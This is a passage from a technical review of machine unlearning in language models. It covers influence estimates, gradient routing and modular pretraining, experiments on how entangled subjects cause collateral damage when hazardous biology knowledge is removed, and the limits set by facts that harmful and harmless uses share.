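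$$H\delta \approx pf, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \approx pH^{-1}f.$$

The adjacent loss therefore changes by about

$$r \cdot \delta \approx p\; r \cdot H^{-1}f.$$

This estimates the dependence $\delta(A \to B)$ that researchers otherwise measure by training a reference model.

The ascent forecast, $f \cdot r$, has no $H^{-1}$, so it can differ greatly from the retraining forecast. Suppose a model has two parameters, with $f = (1, 1)$, $r = (1, 0)$ and a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. For ascent, the collateral damage ratio is 1/2. For retraining, $r \cdot H^{-1}f$ is 0.1 and $f \cdot H^{-1}f$ is 1.1, so the ratio is about 0.09. The high curvature means that the training data strongly constrain the first parameter. Retraining accounts for that constraint because the model still learns from the remaining data, but ascent uses only the forget set.

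This could help explain why filtering viral proteins did so little damage to other proteins while gradient ascent on Wikipedia topics did so much. If many subjects depend on the same mechanisms in the model, training on the retained data will rebuild them.

The derivation has several weak points when applied to a language model. Developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, there may be many minima, and deleting a whole subject is not a small change. The curvature matrix is also far too large to store, with 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with two much smaller ones, one summarising the activations entering the layer and the other the gradients at its output. The crudest approximation leaves out curvature, which turns the influence estimate back into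 the ascent forecast.

### Learning from many training runs

Datamodels avoid the curvature matrix by learning the effect of deletions from examples. A researcher trains many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and records the loss of each on the text of interest. A regression then fits

$$\text{predicted loss} = b + \sum_i w_i \tau_i,$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the subset contains training example $i$ and 0 otherwise. A negative $\tau_i$ means that including the example lowers the loss. To predict the effect of deleting a group, the researcher subtracts its coefficients from the prediction.

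With millions of examples, this takes far more training than one reference model does. It becomes more practical if a developer divides the data into, say, 20 subjects, because only 21 numbers then need to be estimated and a few dozen small models may be enough. Each trial also provides information about every subject, whereas a pair of filtered and unfiltered models provides information about only one.

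The formula assumes that effects add up. Suppose virology papers and epidemiology papers both teach a model how infections spread. Removing either set may do little harm because the other remains, while removing both badly damages the model's medical knowledge. A sum of the separate effects would underestimate that damage unless the researcher added a term for the combination. Influence functions have the same problem with documents that repeat one another, since deleting any single document changes little.

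### How well the estimates predict real retraining

To test influence estimates, researchers delete random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on the rest each time, and compare the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Older methods scored poorly, but a recent one scored very well.

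In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) deleted random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image classifier, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the older methods were no better than guessing.

MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how the final loss depends on the weight of each training example. It does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it does not need to invert the curvature matrix. Each pass back through the run takes about as much compute as training the model, and a researcher who wants to study many test examples separately needs one pass for each. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes approximations that need less compute in that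 case.

Forecasting collateral damage should need far fewer replays, because the average loss on a whole domain counts as one measurement. One replay for medicine gives the influence of every training document on medical loss. The developer can then add up the influences of the documents in any candidate forget set. Comparing 50 forget sets across four adjacent domains would take four replays instead of training 50 new models.

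This accuracy may not carry over to forget sets, because a random 1% of the data contains a little of everything, while a forget set removes nearly all the documents on one subject. The linear estimate is probably least accurate where documents can substitute for one another. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a more demanding test for a small language model, GPT-2. Researchers delete the 50 to 300 passages that a method ranks as most influential, retrain the model, and compare the rise in perplexity with the rise after random deletions. Deleting all the documents on a subject would be an even better test.

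MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights have proportionate effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and must be modified first. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports calculations of this kind for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

The high correlations also depend on fixing the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom used the same starting parameters and data order in every run, so only the deleted data differed. Without that control, runs also differ by chance, which no method can predict from the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that this randomness also affects the retrained models used to judge older methods. Some of those methods' poor scores may therefore come from noise in the test.

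In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training examples that influence methods select are relevant to a model's output. They retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and applied three approximations, including K-FAC and plain gradient similarity. On average, the selected examples were relevant to the grammar or facts under study, but they did not always contain the target property, and how they were relevant varied between settings. A document with high influence on a model's loss on medical text therefore may not be a medical document.

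### Difficulty scores based on curvature

Curvature can also help estimate how hard a single example is to remove. Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, define

$$\text{UGS} = \lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell \rVert,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss. Up to scale, this is how far the parameters would move if training left out the example. In a small image classifier, examples linked to directions of high curvature tended to be harder to forget, with a correlation of 0.57.

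The score has no term for any other domain, so a high value does not show which domain's performance would suffer. Distance in parameter space can also be misleading. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pairs of training runs that were identical except for one row of one batch. The final parameters were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different random seeds, but the barrier between them (the rise in loss along the straight line connecting the two models) was only 3% as high.

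Another problem is that Pan and colleagues approximate the score with a formula that omits curvature. The formula averages products of random vectors with the gradient, and as the number of random vectors grows, this average approaches the plain gradient, not $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they may have tested the length of the gradient instead of the effect of curvature.

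*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) proposes a measure that does include the retained data. It combines the curvature matrices of every pair of one retained and one forgotten example, and is large when the two sets share directions of high curvature. This is closer to what a developer needs, but the number of pairs is the product of the two sets' sizes, so a developer would have to work with samples for anything larger than a small dataset.

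### Gradient similarity and observed side effects

The first evidence for gradient similarity in language models came from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied whether related facts change as they should. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model should also infer that he speaks Arabic. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two answers' probabilities:

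$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\right),$$

where $q$ is a question and $a$ its answer.

Across two editing methods and two models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, GradSim correlated with how well the change spread, by as much as 0.85. It also helped explain some errors. After an edit that made models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria", they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the sentence and its negation were very similar.

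These results are weaker evidence about collateral damage than they appear. Qin and colleagues also tested facts that should have stayed the same after an edit, and for these found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the model's answers. Collateral damage is unwanted change in such facts, so this is a negative result for a developer, although Qin and colleagues take it as confirmation that GradSim matters only where knowledge should change. The edits may have barely affected those facts, leaving little variation to predict. Another possible explanation is that the editing methods insert calculated changes into chosen layers instead of following the gradient, so the first-order argument applies only loosely.

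The 0.85 correlation may also be partly due to the results falling into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A correlation across both clusters can be high even if GradSim predicts little of the variation within each.

Chen, Niu and colleagues tested the dot product on unlearning itself. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and built forget sets at five levels of similarity to the retained images, from an entire category (least similar) to a mixture of all ten (most similar). Correlations between the dot product and the level of similarity were about 0.99. As similarity rose, all the methods they compared had more difficulty forgetting without damaging performance on the retained images. With the most similar set, even their own algorithm could not avoid this damage.

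They also tested a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on invented authors. As expected, the average dot product was higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forgotten text (0.00061) than when it didn't (0.00040). But this comparison covers only two settings, and the near-perfect correlations are with a similarity level the researchers set themselves rather than with the damage. A stronger test would calculate $f \cdot r/\lVert f \rVert^2$ for something like Su and colleagues' hundred forget sets and compare it with the collateral damage ratios measured afterwards.

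Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, report that unlearning did less damage to models whose forget and retain gradients were less aligned. They compared early versions of image classifiers with versions trained until long after they had memorised their data, when accuracy on new images suddenly improved. The later versions' forget and retain gradients were less aligned, and these versions usually forgot more selectively. But they were also better classifiers before unlearning. In one network, accuracy on the retain set was 79% in the early version and 100% in the later one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gradients from the other effects of longer training.

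### Removing the shared part of an update

Some unlearning methods use the overlap between gradients to reduce the damage. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, began by examining how a Llama model with a billion parameters would unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. They compared the parameter update for this fact with the updates for others:

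| Other statement | Cosine with the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 0.84 |
| The Paris fact in German | 0.54 |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 0.16 |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 0.04 |
| Unrelated facts, such as what salt contains | about 0.08 |

Sondej and Yang describe the first result as unlearning Madrid "84% as strongly". This figure is a first-order forecast of damage, not a measurement of how often the model later got the Spanish capital wrong. The update for Paris resembled the update for Madrid far more than it resembled the update for the same fact about Paris in Portuguese, which suggests why unlearning one fact can also damage answers to similarly worded questions.

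At a cosine of 0.84, simple projection would protect the Madrid fact but keep only 29% of the forgetting. It would also protect only the facts whose gradients the developer had included. To test this, Sondej and Yang used the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy to decide which parts of the Paris update to remove, and measured the predicted effect on the Madrid fact. When they filtered individual parameters, the predicted damage to the Madrid fact was still 33% as large as the desired effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Removing whole rows and columns from the update lowered this to 5%.

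Rows and columns work better because the update to a layer's table of parameters is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients coming back from its output. If every statement about capitals shares an activation, that activation affects a whole column of the table. The damaging entries within that column differ from fact to fact, so a filter that selects individual entries based on Rome misses some of those that affect Madrid.

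Because of superposition, the full method, CIR, removes directions instead of single rows or columns. It finds the directions most common across the training text, such as those for ordinary grammar, and removes them from the activations and gradients before calculating the update. What remains should be more specific to the target.

Tests of CIR on Llama-3.1-8B used questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After unlearning, the model was then trained on other facts from the same field to try to restore the lost knowledge. CIR runs stopped once the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while runs of two older methods could continue until it had risen by 3%. After this retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times as large as the best older method's in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. These ratios are so high partly because the older methods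 caused almost no lasting forgetting. On one processor, the biology run took about 5 minutes with CIR, compared with 16 and 106 minutes with the older methods.

The biology test had only 112 questions, and Wikipedia loss can hide damage to virology as easily as an overall exam score can. Still, CIR shows that a forecast should use the update a method will make. If that update is $\Delta$, the predicted damage is $r \cdot \Delta$, which can be much smaller than a forecast based on $r \cdot f$.

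### Repairing the adjacent domain afterwards

Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2026) accept the damage and then repair it. In one experiment, they made an image classifier stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The other four kinds of fish formed the adjacent set, and 95 unrelated kinds of object formed the remote set. The first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the average loss on the remote set steady. This reduced accuracy on the other fish to zero. The second stage retrains the model on the other fish, but removes the parts of each update that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on the remote set. The table gives accuracy on new images, in per cent.

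| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Remote set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| DELETE (imitates altered outputs of the original) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| GDR (corrects conflicting gradients) | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

GDR also adjusts for conflicts between forget and retain gradients, yet it badly damaged recognition of the other fish, probably because they are a small part of the retain set and their gradient hardly affects the average. Cheng and colleagues computed a separate gradient for them.

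Ordinary projection did not work well enough in the second stage, because averages can hide changes in the forget set too. The average loss on aquarium fish stayed constant, but the loss fell almost to zero on some images and rose on others. The model began to recognise 14% of new aquarium fish again. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the losses before and after each change, which keeps the whole distribution in place.

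In a test that removed bees from the category of insects, the penalty lowered accuracy on new pictures of bees from 16.3% to 6.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on other insects from 86.7% to 80.9%. Enforcing forgetting more strictly reduced how much the method could restore.

A reference model trained without aquarium fish scored 83.9% on the other fish, nearly six points more than the unlearned model. It still recognised 38% of the aquarium fish in the forget set, because it had learned what fish look like from the other fish. Some of the remaining damage may therefore come from making the unlearned model forget more than it would have if it had been trained without aquarium fish. The method took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

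The repair was less complete when the two sets were more alike. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, the forgotten and adjacent images belonged to the same category and differed only in whether the person was young or wore glasses. Accuracy on new adjacent images fell from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still classified 25.5% of new forget-domain images correctly.

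## Changing entanglement during training to test whether it causes damage

Two subjects that overlap inside a model usually overlap in their texts too, so a link between internal overlap and damage does not show which kind of overlap causes the damage. To find out, researchers need models trained on the same texts but differing in how entangled the subjects are. They can produce such models by controlling which parameters each document changes during training.

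### Confining a subject to chosen parameters

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general method for this kind of control. In ordinary training, the program works backwards from the loss. It calculates the gradient for a component $v$ by adding up contributions from every component $u$ that receives $v$'s output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to the next:

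$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 prevents the example from changing anything through that connection. The weights affect only the gradients, so the model still uses all its parameters to make predictions. To confine virology, a developer sets the weights for virology documents to 0 everywhere except in a few reserved parameters, and deletes those parameters after training.

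A toy model with two parameters shows how routing differs from ordinary training. Suppose the model's answer to a virology question is $a + b$, the right answer is 1, and only $a$ is reserved for virology. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)^2$, and both parameters start at 0. One step of ordinary training with a step size of 0.5 raises both to 0.5, so deleting $a$ leaves half of the answer in $b$. With routing, only $a$ moves, to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, towards 1, so deleting it removes everything the model learned.

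Routing can separate subjects that would otherwise share structure. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures from them. Without routing, a network trained on only half of the digits could also rebuild the other half quite accurately, so the two halves have much in common. With routing and a penalty on large values, 16 of the numbers came to represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 the digits 5 to 9. When a second network had to rebuild the digits 0 to 4 from the 16 numbers for 5 to 9, it produced almost the same picture each time.

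Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the version of gradient routing that Shilov and colleagues developed, calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. The older version, by Cloud and colleagues, blocks them partway through the calculation, which also changes the gradients of earlier parameters that should keep learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two on Wikipedia, the older version was so inefficient that its final losses resembled those a filtered model reached a fifth of the way through training.

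### How unlabelled text is absorbed

Routing also affects related text that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a 303-million-parameter language model, they routed only predictions of the word "California", confining them to a single number in the activations of several layers. After training, the words most closely linked to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

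In their explanation of absorption, the labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved parameters. The model then uses those features on similar unlabelled text and makes smaller errors there. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the other parameters learn little about the subject. In the toy model, once $a$ has reached 0.875, an unlabelled virology document produces a gradient only an eighth as large as at the start, so $b$ hardly changes.

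The order of training matters in this account. If the unlabelled documents come first, $a$ and $b$ each learn half of the answer, and routing the labelled documents later changes nothing because no error remains.

Cloud and colleagues' comparison with another method, DEMix, supports the explanation. DEMix gives each subject its own module but uses only one module per layer at a time, so the module for a labelled subject cannot help with unlabelled text. They found no absorption with DEMix.

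Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. With masking off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients, relative to parameter size, in the reserved parameters than in the others. However, the other parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion.

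They also measured how much Spanish escaped into the other parameters. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. The share that escaped fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is still very small for a language model.

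Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it could also damage adjacent domains. Deleting the number reserved for "California" might make the model worse at Oregon. Cloud and colleagues' test on hazardous biology carries the same risk. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine" but also "DNA", "gene", "cell" and "tumor". Deleting the reserved parameters initially raised the loss more on general educational web pages (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology papers (by 1.69).

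They then trained the model briefly on general text and on two of the hazardous papers, to repair it and to see whether the removed knowledge would return. Afterwards, its loss was 0.18 higher than the original model's on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on general text, a collateral damage ratio of about 0.18. They did not test ordinary biology separately, although several of the routed words belong to it.

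### Biology and its neighbours on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues measured the adjacent domain when they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and another with a strict filter, which also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

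Like Rathi and Radford, they convert losses to compute, but report the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would need 38% less compute to reach the same loss.

| Test articles | SGTM, after deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

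The negative penalties mean that filtering improved the model on general subjects. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those given filtered data trained for more steps on the remaining articles.

The model with the weak filter is the closest to a reference model for biology. Its 7% penalty suggests that the adjacent subjects depend only slightly on biology articles. The real dependence is probably somewhat greater, because this model also had extra training on the adjacent subjects.

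SGTM's penalty on the same subjects was more than five times as high, and the missing biology articles can't account for the difference. Medical articles contain a lot of biology, and absorption probably drew some of it into the parameters that the developers deleted. Shilov and colleagues regard this as successful removal of biology that wasn't labeled as biology. A developer who wants a model to be good at medicine might regard it as collateral damage. The test can't distinguish between these two cases because it measures loss on whole articles.

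Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter because its biology loss was higher at any given level of loss on adjacent subjects. But they compare models throughout training, so they match a finished SGTM model with a weakly filtered model that is only partly trained and therefore worse at every subject than it would be when finished. When both are fully trained, the weakly filtered model is much better at medicine than the SGTM model and slightly better at biology. SGTM is the better choice only if forgetting slightly more biology is worth being much worse at medicine.

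### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to make biology less entangled with other subjects, and never deleted the reserved parameters. They then applied ordinary unlearning to the models and measured the damage. They kept the forget set and unlearning method the same and changed only the model, whereas earlier studies had compared different forget sets or methods.

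Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with the same design and Wikipedia data as Shilov and colleagues. One had only ordinary training, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They put the ordinary training first because absorption would have separated the subjects substantially, even with little SGTM, if the two kinds of steps had been mixed at random.

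By all three measures (the Variance Entanglement Score, maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance), biology became less entangled with the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest drop came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups, three with more entanglement and three with less.

The entanglement between general and adjacent articles served as a control. SGTM treats these two groups alike, so their entanglement should have stayed the same. It also decreased, but only by a quarter to a third as much as the entanglement between biology and general articles. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this decrease too, because medical and chemical articles contain biology that SGTM would have affected. Biology separated from adjacent articles about two-thirds as much as it did from general articles.

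They then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology while training on general articles. It multiplies the loss on each biology token by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model predicts more confidently get more weight. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.63.

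Weight Divergence Regularization, or WDR, minimises

$$\text{loss on general articles} - \lambda \times \text{typical change in the parameters},$$

where the typical change is the root mean square of all the changes since unlearning began. This formula contains no biology text at all. The method pushes the parameters away from their original values and protects only general knowledge, so the model loses biology because nothing preserves it. The third method was RMU.

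None of the methods trained on adjacent articles, so nothing in training protected the models' performance on them. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings for each method and ran each setting five times, for a total of 480 unlearning runs. They used these runs to draw a trade-off curve for each model and method, then compared the curves at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, or a 49% rise in perplexity.

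| Method | General articles: damage to the most entangled model compared with the least entangled ones | Adjacent articles |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest evidence. The model without SGTM was damaged most at every level of forgetting, and the curves split the models into the same two groups as the entanglement measures did. If chance alone had decided the order of the six models, the three more entangled ones would have ranked as the three worst only one time in twenty.

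With WDR, the averages were in the expected order, but the standard errors overlapped, so the 1.3-fold difference could be due to chance. With RMU, the model with 20% SGTM did not fit the pattern, because it was one of the more entangled models but was damaged about as little as the less entangled ones.

The results for the adjacent domain matter most to a developer who wants to protect medicine while removing virology, and they are less consistent than the general results. The fourfold difference with WGA shows that separating the subjects can protect a closely related one even when the retain set does not include it. RMU caused so little damage to the adjacent domain that Wybitul and colleagues could not tell whether the order of the models was real, but they do not conclude that entanglement has no effect with RMU.

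That slight damage may be consistent with the loss of virology after RMU on the WMDP benchmark, though the two results seem to conflict. The average over all adjacent articles could hide severe damage to a small part of medicine, and the models and the amount of forgetting also differ.

Changing the method affected the damage far more than reducing entanglement did. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to general articles as WDR, whereas lower entanglement reduced the damage at most fourfold. A developer could therefore use an entanglement score to help decide which of two models to unlearn, but could not use it to estimate the size of the damage without having already tested the chosen method.

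### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed properties of the models besides entanglement. One likely example is where each model stores its knowledge of biology. SGTM concentrates this knowledge in a few reserved parameters, which may make it easier to remove whether or not its representations overlap with those of other subjects. Testing a model that stored biology knowledge in a few parameters but still had overlapping representations would help separate the effect of storage location from that of entanglement.

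Another difference between the models is how well they learned biology before unlearning. With the same settings and SGTM throughout, Shilov and colleagues found an 85% compute penalty on biology before they deleted anything. The least entangled models in the unlearning experiment had therefore probably learned much less biology than the ordinary model. Text that a model predicts badly tends to produce larger gradients, so gradient ascent could have raised the loss by the same amount with smaller changes to the parameters, causing less damage elsewhere.

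Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's change from its starting loss, which does not remove this problem. A rise of 0.4 from a high starting loss takes a model closer to one that never learned biology than the same rise from a low starting loss does. They could check the effect by training an ordinary model on fewer biology articles until its biology loss matched that of an SGTM model, and then unlearning both.

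The experiment also uses only one model for each share of SGTM. The five repeats capture chance differences between unlearning runs, but not between training runs. Retraining each model from new random starting points would show whether the exception at 20% with RMU was due to chance.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement inside the model contributes to collateral damage, since neither the texts nor the unlearning methods can explain the differences. The fourfold figure is less certain because it could partly reflect how well the models had learned biology and where they stored it.

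### A separate module for each subject

A developer can add new parameters for each subject instead of reserving part of an existing layer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core network that is always active and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stands in for a specialised or private collection of code.

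When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). On general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. Deleting a subject means switching off its module.

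The share of updates that reach the core directly controls how much the subjects can mix. Roland and colleagues varied it in small models trained on children's stories, with four story topics assigned to modules. They measured performance by the compute ratio. Let $L(s)$ be a curve fitted to an ordinary model's loss after $s$ training steps, $\ell_0$ its final loss and $\ell$ the final loss of the altered model. Then

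$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)},$$

where $L^{-1}$ converts a loss back to a number of steps. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and the altered model's final loss on virology is one that the ordinary model had already reached after 4,000. The ratio is 0.4. A good result is close to 0 for a removed subject and at least 1 for everything else. The compute penalty used for SGTM is roughly 1 minus this ratio.

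| Share of module-topic updates that also reach the core | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Allowing the topics to mix made the model better at everything, including the topics it was supposed to lose. A developer who prevents mixing to get a cleaner removal therefore gives up some of the model's general ability before deleting anything. The model still scored 0.69 on the removed topics with no updates to the core, because a model can learn much of what it needs for one kind of children's story from the others.

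On real text, GRAM performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data when the labels were complete, and it removed knowledge better when they were incomplete. With labels for only half of the training data, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, while general performance was 0.96 and 0.99, respectively. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but did not test this directly.

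A filter with complete labels scored only 0.92 on general text in that experiment. The paper suggests that the specialised papers had also helped the model with general text. If so, that 1% of the data helped as much as about 8% of the compute. However, filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text in the main experiment, which was twice the size, so the effect may depend on the training settings.

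### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM and filtered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. The researchers suggest that small models improve on every subject mostly by learning how language works, which they can do from general text. Larger models gain more from subject-specific facts, so they lose more when those facts are missing.

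This trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when virology is removed, because the reported results at every size are for models that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues trace to a change in how the program combined gradients. They had been showing the smaller models extra specialised text to make up for a weakness in the old procedure, and did not reduce the amount when they fixed that weakness.

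### Whether the tests include virology's neighbours

The main experiment, which used models with 800 million parameters, removed virology. The general data was educational web pages, programming code and a sample of papers from arXiv, a repository used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Educational web pages are bound to include some biology and medicine, so the models had other opportunities to learn about fields related to virology.

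But Roland and colleagues scored the general data as a whole, and the only other subjects they tested were the ones with modules, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which are all far from virology. Damage to immunology or cell biology would affect only the general average, where it could easily go unnoticed.

The source of the virology papers makes such damage more likely. They came from Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical research, and the general data included no comparable collection of other biomedical papers. The virology module was therefore where the model would likely learn how biologists in any field write about genes, proteins and experiments, so switching it off might remove some of that knowledge too.

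An example from Roland and colleagues fits this concern. They took a sentence about how a herpes virus stays dormant and marked the words that became harder to predict without the virology module. Besides "viral", these included "expression", which biologists use for the activity of genes in all organisms. A filtered model also had trouble with the specialised words, so the effect may come from the missing texts instead of the module. Testing the model on immunology and cell biology papers from Europe PMC, with the virology module on and off, would show how far the damage extends.

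### Restricting access instead of removing knowledge

A developer who can switch a subject on and off can use this for access control, giving approved users the full model and everyone else a restricted one, as Li and colleagues proposed for unlearned models. Four GRAM modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each. Switching on all four modules at once did not make the model worse at virology, although it had never trained with all four on.

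SGTM can also produce two versions, but the settings that removed biology best left the full version with the 85% biology penalty mentioned above. With looser settings, Shilov and colleagues reduced that penalty to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%. The full version was also almost as good as an ordinary model on adjacent subjects, with a penalty of 3%.

Access control does not require separate parameters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released that November use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards send many questions on these subjects to less capable models, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

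The restrictions can also cause collateral damage, because they rely on a classifier to identify dangerous questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched an earlier version with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would affect many harmless ones. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier, cutting the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

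This damage is easier to reverse than lost knowledge, since the main model still knew biology and Anthropic only had to retrain the classifier. But because the model keeps its knowledge, a classifier offers less protection than deletion. Someone who gets past the classifier can use everything the model knows, but they would still have to teach virology to a model without the virology module, even after getting past its safeguards.

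## The damage no removal method can avoid

A better removal method or a better-organised model can reduce collateral damage, but neither helps when harmful and harmless uses need the same fact, because a model that has lost the fact can't supply it for either use. Knowing how a pathogen spreads helps health officials decide whom to vaccinate first, and it would also help someone trying to start an outbreak. Similarly, a person who can find flaws in software can repair them or exploit them.

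The unavoidable damage is the least harm that any method could do to any model's performance in the retain domain at a given level of forgetting. Experiments can only set an upper limit on it. On Zephyr, SCRUB lowered the college biology score by about ten points more than RMU did, although RMU removed more of the hazardous knowledge. Those ten extra points of damage were therefore avoidable, and some of the five-point drop under RMU may have been too. A lower limit has to come from an argument about the subject matter.

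### Rebuilding an ability from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues argue that complete removal would damage much more than the facts that harmful and benign uses share. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild that knowledge from basic programming concepts. Removing the capability completely would mean removing those concepts too, which would leave the model of little use to programmers. The model could also become less safe, because it might no longer recognise and avoid security flaws in new contexts. Barez and colleagues do not test these claims.

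*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the argument precise for simple facts. Suppose a model has learned a set of facts $K$ and can apply certain rules of deduction. Unlearning removes a subset $U$, which includes the target fact $k$. The unlearning is "deep" only if $k$ does not follow from the remaining facts, $K \setminus U$, under those rules.

For example, a model might know that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben is Cara's father. If a developer deletes only the fact that Ann is Cara's grandmother, the model can still infer it from the other two facts, so the developer must also delete one of those. If the model also knows that Cara's full brother Dan is Ann's grandson, it has a second route to the same conclusion, which the developer must also break. The unavoidable damage is the smallest set of harmless facts whose deletion breaks every route. *Making LLMs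 Truly Forget* (2026) describes the search for such facts as working backwards from the target to the premises that support it.
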